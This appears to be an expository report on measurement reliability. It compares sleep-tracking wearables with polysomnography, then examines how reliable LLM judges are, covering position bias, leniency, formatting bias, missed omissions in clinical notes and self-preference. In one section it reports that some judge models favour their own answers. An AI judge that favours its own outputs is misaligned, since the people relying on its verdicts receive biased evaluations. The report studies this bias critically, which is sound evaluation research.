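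Overall accuracy is even more misleading. The Garmin's accuracy, calculated from its sensitivity and specificity, was about 86%, but a device that always reported sleep would have been right about 85% of the time for the same people. The same calculation gives 89% for the Apple Watch, the best of the six, against 84% for a device that always reports sleep. Across all six devices, the improvement over always reporting sleep was between one and five percentage points.

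Düking and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which six wearables agreed with polysomnography on 86% to 89% of epochs, and they conclude that the evidence supports using most wearables to assess sleep. That agreement alone cannot support the conclusion, because among healthy people who sleep for 88% of the night, a device with no sensors could agree on 88% of epochs by labelling every epoch as sleep.

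The average error can also be misleading for total sleep time. In the Antwerp study, the Fitbit Sense had the smallest average error, an overestimate of 6 minutes, but its estimates for individual nights ranged from roughly two hours too short to more than two hours too long. These errors mostly cancelled out in the average. The Apple Watch overestimated by 20 minutes on average but was closer on a typical night, with an error of 28 minutes against the Fitbit's 35. Errors in waking time tend not to cancel out, because nearly all of them are in the same direction. The Garmin recorded an average of 4 minutes awake after first falling asleep, while polysomnography recorded 42.

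### When studies of one watch disagree

The Apple Watch 8 scored a kappa of 0.30 in a South Korean study and 0.53 in an Antwerp study. Its specificity was similar in both, at 45% and 52%, so the results differ mostly in how well the watch identified sleep stages. It detected 43% of REM epochs in the South Korean study and 69% in the Antwerp study.

Differences between the participants may explain part of the gap. The Korean group slept worse, and even within that study the watch did better at the hospital than at the clinic. The methods also differed. Lee and colleagues had two technicians score each night and physicians review the result, compared the records second by second, and counted the wearer as awake until the tracker started recording. Schyvens and colleagues used one technician and compared 30-second epochs. The software may have changed between the studies, since the Korean team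 updated every device in March 2023 and then switched off automatic updates, while the Antwerp team collected data until August 2024 and acquired its Apple Watch late. With 26 wearers in one study and 20 in the other, chance could also account for some of the gap.

Several of Lee's co-authors worked for Asleep, the company that makes SleepRoutine, which came first in the tests. The team also had to request SleepRoutine's raw data from Asleep. The result may still be right, since listening for breathing and movement is a plausible way to detect waking. But many small choices in such a study could favor the company's product, so an independent team should repeat it before anyone treats 0.56 as the app's established accuracy. The Antwerp paper lists no affiliations with a device maker.

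Verily's 70% specificity comes from the company's test of its own watch on 41 people without insomnia or sleep apnea. The test nights were new but came from the same laboratory as the 30 tuning nights. *Accuracy of Three Commercial Wearable Devices for Sleep Tracking in Healthy Adults* (Robbins, Weaver and colleagues, 2024) likewise tested the Oura, Fitbit Sense 2 and Apple Watch 8 only on people aged 20 to 50 without a sleep disorder, so its results may not match those from a sleep clinic.

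### Patients and broken nights

Sensitivity and specificity sometimes stay about the same in patients. Labie, Runge and colleagues (2025), in *Can a Commercially Available Smartwatch Device Accurately Measure Nighttime Sleep Outcomes*, tested the Fitbit Sense at home on 53 people with knee osteoarthritis and insomnia. Its sensitivity was 96% and its specificity 51%, close to the Antwerp figures for the same model. Agreement was still worse on nights with less sleep and more awakenings, as expected of a device that misses about half the waking time.

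In the Chinese sleep-clinic study described earlier, Guo and colleagues found that a Huawei watch had an average specificity of 44%. Specificity varied widely between wearers, with a standard deviation of 32 percentage points, so the watch detected most of the waking time in some people and almost none in others. Some of that spread is chance, because a person who is awake for only ten minutes contributes 20 waking epochs. The study also excluded anyone who slept for less than four hours, which left out some of the nights on which a tracker is likely to do worst. The watch detected 92% of sleeping epochs in patients with sleep apnea, compared with 97% in healthy people.

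In a 2026 patient study, Zhai and colleagues report moderate agreement with polysomnography for the three trackers they checked: a bed sensor, a sleep monitor and a headband. The evidence is limited because technical failures and recruitment problems meant they had usable data from the three devices on only 36 to 47 of 56 nights.

In a 2026 review, Srivali and Cheungpasitporn examined whether trackers reflect how well people feel they slept. *Scientists Discover a Serious Problem With Sleep Trackers* (Cassella, 2026) reports that tracker data explained only 2.5% to 16.2% of the differences in felt sleep quality across five studies with about 2,000 participants. A better sensor would not necessarily fix this, since people can have a normal polysomnography recording and still wake unrefreshed. For that reason, doctors diagnose insomnia from symptoms and sleep diaries.

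### How far human scorers agree

All these figures are calculated as if a technician's scoring were correct, but technicians disagree with each other. Labie and colleagues had two people score each home recording independently, and their kappa was 0.68. Schyvens and colleagues cite 0.75 from earlier research, while the two scorers in the Verily study reached 0.91 on healthy sleepers in a laboratory. Wang cites 0.80 to 0.85 for individual scorers against a consensus. These figures are not strictly comparable with those in the table, because scorers must distinguish five stages, which is slightly harder than the task in the watch studies, where the two lightest stages are merged.

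When scorers disagreed, the Labie and Verily teams used a third scorer to settle the dispute. Schyvens and colleagues used a single technician to avoid differences between scorers, but this only hides the problem, because that technician's habits become part of the reference standard.

As a rough guide, if two equally good scorers make independent mistakes and agree at 0.75, each agrees with the truth at about 0.87, the square root of 0.75. A perfect watch would then score only about 0.87 against either of them. The wrist devices in the table scored between 0.21 and 0.53, so the scorers' mistakes cannot explain most of the shortfall.

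Technicians' scoring errors cannot explain the low specificity either. Suppose 10% of the epochs a technician marks as waking are really sleep. A watch that detects half of true waking epochs and mislabels 5% of sleeping epochs as waking would appear to have a specificity of 45.5% instead of 50%. Scoring errors of this size make a watch look only slightly worse at detecting waking than it is.

### Heart rate and energy expenditure

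Watches measure heart rate much more accurately than sleep. *Keeping Pace with Wearables* (Doherty, Baldwin and colleagues, 2024) combined 24 systematic reviews covering 249 validation studies of consumer devices. The table shows its figures for heart rate and energy expenditure alongside the Antwerp results for sleep.

| Quantity | What the device uses | Usual reference | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
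| Heart rate | Pulses in the light signal | Electrocardiogram or chest strap | About ±3% |
| Energy expenditure | Movement and heart rate | Measured gas exchange or heat | −3% on average, ranging from −21% to +15% |
| Sleep or waking | Movement and heart rate | Polysomnography | Misses 4–8% of sleep and 48–71% of waking |
| Sleep stage | Movement and heart rate | Polysomnography | Kappa of 0.21 to 0.53 |

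Wearables measure heart rate most accurately because each pulse in the sensor's light signal corresponds to a heartbeat, and the software mostly has to count them. Even so, Fitbit devices underestimated heart rate by about 3 beats per minute on average, and by more during cycling.

Wearables have to infer energy expenditure from movement and heart rate, and two people with the same readings may burn different amounts. The average error of −3% looks as good as the figure for heart rate only because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel. Heart rate from a watch therefore provides much better training labels than calories or sleep stages from the same watch.

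### Blood oxygen and skin tone

Pulse oximeters, which estimate how much oxygen the blood carries, have a well-documented error that varies with skin color. They compare how much red and infrared light passes through the skin, and skin pigment also absorbs light. In *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (2020), Sjoding, Dickson and colleagues compared hospital oximeters with blood samples from arteries. Among patients whose oximeter showed a reassuring 92% to 96%, the blood sample showed a dangerously low level, below 88%, in about 12% of Black patients and 4% of white patients.

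In draft guidance published in January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration recommended that manufacturers test medical oximeters on at least 150 people with a wide range of skin tones. In its 2013 guidance, it had recommended testing as few as ten people, two of them with dark skin. The draft does not cover watches sold as general wellness products, many of which also display blood oxygen.

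The evidence on those watches would probably not reveal the same bias. Doherty and colleagues found five studies of the Apple Watch Series 6, whose readings differed from the reference by up to 2 percentage points on average, but the reference was typically another pulse oximeter. If both devices read too high on dark skin, they will agree even though both are wrong. A model trained on oximeter readings to flag low oxygen could likewise miss more cases in Black patients and still score well when tested against other oximeter readings.

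Sleep trackers use the same kind of light sensor, so skin tone might affect them too, but the studies above can't show whether it does. Most of the Antwerp participants had light skin, and the researchers did not record skin tone systematically. The Verily team did record it, but had too few people in each group for a formal comparison.

### Devices and versions nobody has tested

Most consumer wearables have no independent validation. Doherty and colleagues listed 310 devices released since 2003 and found that researchers had validated only 34 of them, or 11%, for at least one measure. If each device can report heart rate, steps, sleep, physical activity and energy expenditure, there are 1,550 combinations of device and measure. Researchers had validated 54 of these, or 3.5%.

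The 3.5% figure is rough and could be too high or too low. Some of the older devices surely can't measure all five quantities, which makes the coverage look worse than it is. The count also includes only studies already covered by a systematic review, so it misses recent ones. And because researchers favour popular brands, especially Fitbit and Apple, the share of users with a tested device is probably well above 11%. But "validated" here means only that somebody compared the device with a reference standard, and the device may have proved inaccurate.

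A later review of reviews, *Can consumer wearables support outpatient health monitoring* (2026), found that research still concentrates on healthy people. It also found that some reviews identify a device only as "Fitbit" or group all wristwatches together, which makes their error rates hard to apply to a specific model.

Software updates make even good validation studies outdated. Doherty and colleagues note that companies typically release new hardware every year and new software several times a year, much faster than researchers can recruit volunteers and publish. Labie and colleagues recorded the exact firmware version they tested, so readers can at least tell which version the figures describe. Owners may not know when their watches have updated automatically.

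An update can create a false trend even when it improves the device. If a man sleeps for 400 minutes and lies awake for 80 every night, a watch with 95% sensitivity and 30% specificity records 380 + 56 = 436 minutes of sleep. After an update that raises specificity to 50%, it records 380 + 40 = 420. He appears to have lost 16 minutes of sleep, and a model trained on his data from both periods would learn from measurements with different error rates.

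Changes well downstream of the sensor can have effects of the same size. In *Capturing Real-World Habitual Sleep Patterns With a Novel User-Centric Algorithm*, Master, Annis and colleagues (2025) reprocessed Fitbit records from 8,563 people without altering the underlying sleep logs. Fitbit's default method starts a new log whenever someone is awake for an hour or more, and counts only the longest log ending on each calendar day as the main sleep. If a woman sleeps from 10 pm to 11:30 pm, lies awake until 1:30 am and then sleeps until 6:30 am, the default method keeps the last five hours and drops the rest. Her night looks short but unbroken, although she slept for 6.5 of 8.5 hours.

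Master and colleagues wrote a method that joins separate pieces of recorded sleep according to each person's usual sleeping hours. It added an average of 17.6 minutes of sleep and 13.9 minutes of waking per night for the quarter of participants with the most irregular sleep patterns. Because they published the method, other researchers can allow for the change. If a company made a similar change without announcing it, users would have to work out the reason for the difference themselves.

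### What many nights can make up for

A watch can still be the better instrument for some purposes, because a night of polysomnography is expensive and may not be typical. Sensors and an unfamiliar bed can disturb sleep, and sleep time also varies from night to night. If that variation has a standard deviation of 60 minutes, even a perfectly accurate night of polysomnography will typically miss the person's average by about 60 minutes. The watch from the earlier example has random noise with a standard deviation of 30 minutes and a constant bias of 20 minutes. Averaging over 28 nights reduces the combined error from nightly variation and noise to about 13 minutes. With the bias included, the total error is about 24 minutes.

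The bias matters even less to someone who only wants to know whether they are sleeping more than last month, since a constant 20-minute error cancels out when the two months are compared. This is the main argument for using wearables to follow trends within one person. Schyvens and colleagues therefore recommend the two Fitbits and the Apple Watch for tracking large, lasting changes in sleep. But they observed each participant for only one night, so their data cannot show that a device's error for the same person stays constant from month to month.

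Sleep trackers may not accurately follow changes in one person's sleep. In the Verily study, the watch overestimated short sleep and underestimated long sleep. Across participants, each extra minute of sleep on polysomnography corresponded to only about 0.71 extra minutes on the watch, and each extra minute of deep sleep to only 0.23. If the same relation holds within one person, a real gain of 20 minutes of deep sleep would appear on the watch as about 5. The watch's average error for deep sleep was only about 5 minutes, so it would look excellent to anyone who did not check whether its readings followed differences between participants. Repeated nights of polysomnography on the same people would show how well trackers follow individual trends.

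Long home studies suggest that total sleep time is the safest measure to follow. In *Comparing wearable and nearable devices for sleep monitoring* (Boysen, Færevik and colleagues, 2026), 34 Norwegian care workers used a wrist device and a bedside radar for up to six weeks. Over 620 nights, the two devices differed by an average of 4 minutes in total sleep, but by more than an hour on some nights. They agreed poorly on deep sleep and on time awake during the night. Without polysomnography, the study cannot show which device was more accurate.

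Wearables also let researchers study far more people than a laboratory could. Master and colleagues analysed Fitbit records that contained 8.45 million sleep logs and covered a median of 4.2 years per person. Developers have begun to train sleep-advice models on Fitbit data, and researchers have estimated sleep stages from wrist recordings in UK Biobank, a large British health study. Later sections cover both.

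## How reliable language-model judges are

An LLM judge usually has the whole question and answer in its prompt, so its errors come mostly from how it processes them and from what its instructions ask for, unlike those of a watch that mislabels lying still awake as sleep because its sensors record too little. The best judges now pick the correct answer out of two more than 95% of the time on one hard test, but judges from the same period did little better than chance at detecting that a fact was missing from a clinical note.

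### From prompt to verdict

In the simplest setup, a developer puts a question, an answer and some instructions into a prompt, and the judge model writes a reply that contains a verdict. Singh and colleagues distinguish three formats: the judge may score one answer (for instance from 1 to 5), classify it as acceptable or not, or choose the better of two. The last format, known as pairwise judging, is the most common.

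Many judge prompts include a rubric (a list of criteria) or an instruction to reason step by step before deciding. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared several such prompts. With the rubric prompt, the judge had to score accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning, and separately give a verdict of A, B or tie, so the verdict did not have to follow from the scores.

Some prompts include a reference answer, so the judge only has to compare two texts. Without a reference, the judge has to work out the right answer itself and may accept a wrong solution to a problem it cannot solve. But a judge given a faulty reference will probably repeat the error.

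Zheng and colleagues popularized language-model judges in 2023 with MT-Bench, a set of conversations for which people had voted on the better reply. Soumik reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with those votes more than 80% of the time.

After the judge replies, a program has to extract the verdict, and this step can fail. In one experiment by Yang and colleagues, the program counted an unreadable first reply as a vote for answer A. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had a judge mark 210 short answers and got usable output for 180. The failures included every answer to two of the 15 questions, so dropping the failures removed those two questions from the results.

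### Consistency

A judge is consistent if it gives the same verdict when someone repeats the question or reorders the answers. It is accurate if its verdicts match trusted labels, often called gold labels. It has construct validity if its verdicts respond to the quality it is supposed to measure. A judge can have any one of these properties and lack another.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 judge models in March and April 2026. One of the smaller models, Qwen 3 8B, scored 0.992 out of 1 for repeatability. But it picked the answer in one position about 69% of the time, even though the researchers showed it each pair of answers in both orders. They had set the models to produce their most probable output each time, so high repeatability was expected and is weak evidence of quality.

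The *flip rate* is the share of answer pairs on which a judge's verdict changes when the two answers swap places. For the 16 judges that Norman and colleagues tested, the median flip rate was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder set of questions with objectively correct answers. GPT-4o-mini's rate was 13% on MT-Bench and 38% on JudgeBench. Larger models generally flip less, but MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts in Yang and colleagues' tests.

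The flip rate also limits accuracy. If one answer is correct and the judge changes its choice when the order is swapped, it is right in exactly one of the two orders. Average accuracy over both orders therefore cannot exceed 1 − f/2, where f is the flip rate. This limit is about 93% for a judge that flips on 14.7% of pairs and 81% for one that flips on 38%.

A judge can often change its verdict when the two answers are swapped, even if it favours neither position overall, because the cases where it favours the first answer and those where it favours the second cancel out. *BabelJudge* (2026), which tested judging in several languages, found acceptable overall position bias in every language, but in Swahili the verdict stayed the same after a swap only 48% of the time. Checking only how often the first answer won would have missed this inconsistency.

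The usual remedy for order effects is to ask the judge twice, once with the answers in each order, and record a tie if the verdicts differ. This removes the effect of order but doubles the number of judgments, and it doesn't correct mistakes the judge makes in both orders.

### Accuracy against gold labels

A judge's measured accuracy depends heavily on the test. On JudgeBench, Norman and colleagues found that judges agreed with the labels between 65% and 96% of the time, with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 at the top. On MT-Bench, where the labels are human preferences, all 21 judges scored between 79% and 85%. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench and the second-lowest on JudgeBench, so its success at predicting human preferences did not carry over to recognising correct answers.

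Kappa on MT-Bench was only 0.38 to 0.51, which is 34 to 41 points below the agreement rate. The paper attributes this gap to chance agreement, but chance cannot explain all of it. If the three labels (A, B and tie) are equally common, 85% agreement gives a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.78. The likelier reason is that the agreement rate leaves out pairs that people called ties, while kappa seems to include them. The judges may therefore be worse at recognising ties than the agreement rate suggests, but not as close to guessing as the gap implies.

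The study also tested seven models with their built-in reasoning switched off, and its newest judges date from March 2026. Current models with reasoning switched on may do better.

A single accuracy figure also doesn't show the direction of the errors. Zhu wrote short science answers that each contained a random selection of ten checklist points, so the correct marks were known in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked only 4.7% of the points wrongly overall, but it credited 10.4% of the absent points and rejected only 0.1% of the present ones, so a pass mark based on its scores would let through too many answers.

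The same leniency can be far more serious in medicine. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe an evaluation of a pediatric decision-support system in which judges agreed with physicians on a graded safety scale. But when prompted to give a pass or fail, the judges passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe.

### Length and formatting

Two 2026 studies tested the same five models for a preference for long answers and reached opposite conclusions. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the verdict and the difference in length between two answers. Soumik expanded each of 50 answers to about 2.8 times its length without trying to improve its quality, then counted how often the judge chose the longer version rather than calling a tie. The last two columns of the table show the share of verdicts for the longer or formatted version minus the share for the other,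 on a scale from −1 to +1.

| Judge | Length correlation (Norman) | Preference for longer version (Soumik) | Preference for formatted version (Soumik) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.001 | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.003 | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.001 | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 0.003 | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.004 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

The controlled pairs are better evidence because length is confounded with quality in ordinary pairs. If longer answers tend to be more complete, even an unbiased judge should choose them more often, so a correlation near zero is hard to interpret. With only 50 pairs, though, small values such as GPT-4o's could be due to chance. Lengthening a text without changing its content is also hard. When Chen and colleagues padded scientific claims, their three annotators often disagreed about whether the longer sentence claimed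 more.

None of the five models simply rewarded length. When Soumik cut answers short, all five preferred the longer, complete version at least 88% of the time. A preference for length may also depend on the language, since *BabelJudge* measured a susceptibility of 0.075 in English and 0.250 in Hindi.

Most language-model judges preferred formatted text more strongly than people did. The comparison used pairs of texts with the same content, one in plain prose and one with markup such as headings and bullet points. On 30 of these pairs, two people chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Readability alone therefore probably does not explain the judges' preference.

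### Whether verdicts follow the quality being judged

A judge that gives every answer the same score would pass every test of whether length or order affects its verdict, so Chen and colleagues also made small edits that should change the verdict.

The judges had to decide whether a scientific claim went further than its evidence. Some edits widened the claim, for example from one population to all populations. Others made it more certain, for example by deleting "may". Three annotators labeled the edits independently, and an edit counted only if at least two agreed it made the claim overreach. Control edits changed only the wording or layout.

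The researchers had seven judges give graded scores, and set each judge's cutoff so that it kept its verdict on at least 90% of the control edits. At those cutoffs, the judges changed their verdict on only 32% of the edits that should have changed it. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best, at 56%, and Llama 4 Scout did worst, at 9%. The judges responded to 38% of the edits that widened a claim, 26% of those that made it more certain, and 21% of those that removed a hedge.

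These were mostly small, fast models, so stronger judges may do better. Part of the shortfall may also come from the scale, because a judge that uses only a few of the available scores cannot reflect a slight change. A judge that responded to only a third of relevant changes could still do very well on a consistency test.

### Missing facts in clinical notes

AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. Human audits have found that most of their errors are omissions, so detecting missing facts is an important task for a judge. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tests how well judges do this, and Abou Mrad and colleagues rely on the result in their clinical argument.

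The researchers made one change to each copy of a complete note, removing a fact in 293 cases and adding or altering one in 202. Eight simple judge designs then compared each note with the transcript. Some checked only that the transcript supported the note, while others also checked for anything missing. Each design gave either a yes-or-no answer or a score, and judged each note either once or eight times.

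The judges ranked the flawed note below its intact copy 79% to 94% of the time when a fact had been added or altered, counting ties as half. When a fact had been removed, they did so only 50% to 63% of the time (chance is 50%). A judge of this kind that Fox and colleagues run in their own product showed the same gap, scoring 89% for additions and alterations and 52% for omissions.

In practice a judge sees one note without an intact copy beside it. Youden's J, the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, ranged from −0.01 to 0.10 across the eight designs. The highest value came from a judge that flagged 42% of the notes with omissions but also 32% of the intact ones.

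Omissions may be harder for a judge to catch than added errors because they leave no text in the note to examine. Fox and colleagues therefore had a model list the facts in the transcript and check whether each one appeared in the note. One version did this in several steps and caught 25% of the notes with omissions, with a 2.7% false-alarm rate. Another used a single prompt and caught 37%, with a 6.2% false-alarm rate. These results raise J to about 0.22 and 0.31, respectively, but both versions still missed most of the notes with omissions.

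The eight designs ran without reasoning and under a tight output limit. A Gemini judge with one of the same prompts caught about 20% of the notes with omissions, with a false-alarm rate below 4%, but its provider did not let users turn reasoning off, so it is unclear whether the model or the reasoning helped. Physicians are not reliably better. In an earlier study that Fox and colleagues cite, reviewers of AI-drafted patient messages caught only a quarter to a third of planted errors, though they caught omissions about as often as other errors.

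### One judge, two instructions

Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an audit, *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), for the jump from 9.3% to 79.0%. Three commercial scribes wrote 565 notes on 142 consultations, and a model searched the notes for possible errors. For the comparison, the same model, Claude Opus 5, reviewed 1,295 suspected errors from 115 notes twice each.

Under the strict instruction, the judge had to reject a suspected error if there was any defensible reason to, while under the lenient one it had to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before signing the note. With the same notes, transcripts and settings, the judge confirmed 121 errors under the strict instruction and 1,023 under the lenient one. The 1,023 included all of the 121. The share of notes with at least one confirmed error rose from 28% to 97%.

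Neither percentage is the scribes' true error rate. In the full audit, which combined two strict judges with a tiebreaker, two clinicians working separately upheld 32 of 33 confirmed errors. But they also judged all 13 of the rejected suspicions they reviewed to be real errors. This suggests that the strict standard leaves out real errors as well as trivial ones, but those 13 came from a group that the judges had rated important, so they do not show how many of the other rejections were mistakes.

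Changing an instruction can move a judge's threshold without making it better at telling good texts from bad. Fox and colleagues tested this in their study of omissions, using 300 physician-labeled medical texts, none of which contained an omission. Adding a request to check for completeness raised the share of flawed texts flagged from 88% to 97%, but it also raised the false-alarm rate from 53% to 73%, so J, the difference between the two rates, fell from 0.35 to 0.24.

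### Why reliability coefficients partly describe the answers

Psychologists have long used reliability coefficients to assess exams, and some researchers now apply them to LLM judges. Zhu shows that these coefficients can be misleading, because they depend on the answers being judged as well as on the judge.

One of them, KR-20, measures whether the points on a checklist tend to go together. If there are K points and the average correlation between their marks is r, it is approximately

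K·r / (1 + (K − 1)·r).

In Zhu's experiment, K was 10 and r was 0.098, which gives a coefficient of 0.52. A perfect judge could produce this coefficient, and could also produce a higher or lower one on different answers. If the answers ranged from excellent to terrible, an answer that satisfied one point would more often satisfy the others. If that raised r to 0.2, the coefficient would be 0.71. If all the answers were equally good and satisfied different points at random, the coefficient would be about zero.

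Claude Haiku 4.5's marks gave a KR-20 of 0.5223, close to the 0.5231 from the error-free marks, but this was partly luck. Random errors would have lowered KR-20 to about 0.47, but the judge's errors clustered within answers and questions, which raised it again. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.7%, changing only how much the answers varied in quality moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68.

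A low coefficient may mean that the answers were too similar, and a high one may hide repeated errors. Zhu recommends computing the same coefficient on gold marks, to show what coefficient an error-free judge would have received, and reporting how often the judge wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects answers. Both require trusted labels for at least some of the answers.

### How much self-preference is real

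Several studies since 2024 have reported that judges favour their own answers. Early studies did not always check whether those answers were better. Later ones looked only at cases where the judge's own answer was wrong or inferior, but a vote for that answer may reflect an error rather than self-preference. A model that cannot solve a problem may also be unable to recognise a correct solution, whoever wrote it.

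In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) separated the two explanations. They measured the probability a judge gave to its own inferior answer when comparing it with a better one. Then they replaced the judge's answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question, and counted only the difference between the two probabilities as self-preference.

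On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers a probability of 35.5% and other models' wrong answers almost exactly the same. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers 62% and other models' about 43%, a self-preference of 19 points. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained after controlling for the probability given to other models' wrong answers.

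Results varied widely around that average. Some judges favoured other models' inferior answers over their own, which offsets real self-preference elsewhere in the average. Half of the experiments still showed a statistically significant effect, and the larger Qwen models had some of the clearest effects. Most of the models tested are at least a generation old.

The control also has a weakness, since two wrong answers may not be equally convincing. The researchers got similar results when they used only stand-ins that gave the same wrong answer. But if a stand-in comes from the judge's own model family, the subtraction may also remove the judge's preference for that family's style. The study gives good reason to distrust the older, larger estimates, but it doesn't justify letting a model grade itself against its competitors.

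### Labels that cannot validate a judge

High agreement with gold labels is good evidence that a judge is reliable only if the judge has to assess quality to reach it. Suppose a developer prompts a model to write one careful and one exaggerated version of each claim, and labels each version by the prompt that produced it. The labels may all be correct, but if the careful versions are always shorter, a judge that can't detect exaggeration could match every label by picking the shorter text.

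Chen and colleagues define *validation power* as people's agreement with the labels minus the agreement of the best predictor that sees only surface features such as length, punctuation and formatting. If the difference is near zero, a judge's score on those labels cannot show whether the judge assesses the intended quality.

In one collection with labels of the kind just described, the surface predictor chose correctly in 99.6% of pairs. On the public collections mentioned earlier, its accuracy was only 55% (RM-Bench) to 67% (MT-Bench), where guessing would give 50%. To control for length, RewardBench, another of these collections, requires the preferred answer to be no longer than the rejected one, but as a result, always choosing the shorter answer is right in about 60% of pairs. RM-Bench instead includes every answer in three styles, which worked better.

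The argument is decisive for the 99.6% collection but much weaker for the public benchmarks. A judge that scores 85% on MT-Bench has done better than the predictor that used only surface features. That predictor also learned each benchmark's quirks from its labels, which an ordinary judge may never have seen, and it did poorly when trained on one benchmark and tested on another. Its success shows only that a judge could have used surface cues. One way to test whether a judge did use them is to score it separately on the pairs the predictor gets wrong.

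### When the judge changes

Replacing a judge can change a system's score even if the system's outputs stay the same. In the scribe audit, Fox and colleagues had two models review the same notes under the strict instruction. Claude Opus 5 reported at least one error in 28% of the notes, and GPT-5.5 in 55%. If a hospital switched from Claude Opus 5 to GPT-5.5 between two reports, the share of its scribe's notes with errors would appear to nearly double.

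Judges with similar accuracy can still disagree. The successive MiniMax releases that Yang and colleagues tested differed in accuracy by at most 2.2 percentage points on pairwise tests. But two judges that are each right on 86% of pairs can disagree on up to 28% of them if they err on different pairs. A different model came first on each of the three pairwise tests, so there was no single best judge.

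Keeping the judge fixed avoids that problem, but the judge may become less accurate on newer models' answers. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, judges lost between 0.9 and 6.2 points on stronger models' answers. Judges trained on those stronger answers did about as well on the older answers as judges trained for them, with differences from −3.3 to +2.1 points. Retraining a judge on new answers therefore need not make it much worse at judging old ones.

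Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend recording the judge's full configuration and rescoring a fixed set of clinician-labeled cases after each change. Because the cases stay the same, a shift in their scores means the judge has changed. This check matters most for models that run on a provider's servers, because the provider may update them without notice. The fixed cases will gradually stop resembling current ones, so clinicians also have to review new cases.

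### When experts disagree

All these accuracy figures assume there is a right answer to compare with. Abou Mrad and colleagues distinguish questions of fact from questions on which experts can reasonably differ. Whether a note includes the instruction to seek emergency care is a question of fact, so if two clinicians disagree, one has made a mistake that a third can correct. Whether a note is complete enough may have several defensible answers. For such questions, they suggest reporting where the judge falls within the range of clinicians' opinions instead of reducing those opinions to one label.

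In a study of 124 urology consultations, three academic urologists reviewed the problems that an AI auditor had flagged. Their agreement on which flags were meaningful was only slight to fair, so the auditor's measured accuracy depended on which urologist served as the reference.

A judge can agree with human labels more closely than people agree with each other. On one set of technical questions, Yang and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.62 between the best judge and human labels, and 0.56 between people. The higher kappa does not make the judge better than a person. By the rough rule used earlier for sleep technicians, a perfect judge would reach about 0.75 (the square root of 0.56) against one of these people. On another test, people reached 0.92 and the best judge 0.75, so the judge clearly fell short of human agreement.

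Some disagreement between judges comes from vague questions. When Fox and colleagues had two leading models grade the importance of clinical details, their agreement, measured by kappa, was only 0.18. With a written rubric that defined each grade, it was 0.66. The second comparison also used a different pair of models and different details, so the rubric may not account for the whole improvement.

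## Using one instrument for both training and testing

A carpenter wants boards two metres long. The first centimetre of the tape measure has broken off, so a board that reads 200 cm is really 199 cm long. The carpenter cuts fifty boards to the 200 mark and checks them with the same tape. The check catches a few boards where the saw slipped, but all the others read 200. When a colleague delivers a board that is exactly two metres long, it reads 201 and the carpenter sends it back.

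The same thing can happen with a model:

1. A developer trains the model on an instrument's readings.
2. The model learns whatever part of the readings' error its inputs predict.
3. The test labels come from the same instrument, so they contain the same error on the same kinds of cases.
4. Reproducing the error therefore raises the test score, and the test cannot reveal it.

The watch from the earlier examples adds 20 minutes to everyone's sleep and has random noise with a standard deviation of 30 minutes. Against new readings from the watch, a model that always predicts 20 minutes too much has a typical (root-mean-square) error of 30 minutes. A model that predicts true sleep time exactly has an error of √(30² + 20²), or about 36 minutes, so the test ranks it below the biased model.

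### How shared errors raise a score

With yes-or-no labels, the effect is a matter of counting. Let m be the share of test cases on which the model is wrong, l the share on which the label is wrong, and b the share on which both are wrong. Adding m and l counts b twice, so at least one of the two is wrong on m + l − b of the cases, and both are right on 1 − m − l + b. The model also agrees with the label when both are wrong, because there is only one wrong answer to give. So

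agreement = (1 − m − l + b) + b = 1 − m − l + 2b.

The table shows what happens when the labels are wrong on 10% of cases.

| Model | Both wrong | Test score | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% wrong, never on the same cases as the labels | 0% | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 10% wrong, independently of the labels | 1% | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 10% wrong, half of it on the same cases | 5% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 10% wrong, always on the same cases | 10% | 1.00 | 0.90 |
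| Perfect | 0% | 0.90 | 1.00 |

A perfect model scores lower than an exact copy of the instrument. A perfect model scores 1 − l, and an imperfect one scores higher whenever b is greater than m/2, that is, when more than half of its errors fall on cases where the label is also wrong. The score alone does not show whether this has happened. A score of 0.90 could come from the perfect model or from one that is wrong on one case in ten.

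Even a model that copies the instrument crudely can outscore a perfect one. The watch correctly labels 97% of sleeping epochs and 46% of waking ones. In people who sleep for 80% of the night, it is right on 86.8% of epochs, so a perfect model tested against its labels would score 0.868. But the watch labels 88.4% of all epochs as sleep, so a model that calls every epoch sleep would score 0.884, even though it never detects waking.

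### Where the argument can fail

The argument applies only to errors that can be predicted from the inputs. If an instrument's mistakes are random, a model that averages over many of them can become more accurate than its training labels. Something like this may have happened in *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026), a study of ranking models that learn cultural norms from an LLM judge's labels. An evaluator separate from the training judge gave a small model trained on a larger model's output 0.771 for ranking quality (1 is best), and gave the larger model 0.577. The paper attributes this to the small model's lack of capacity to learn the larger one's quirks.

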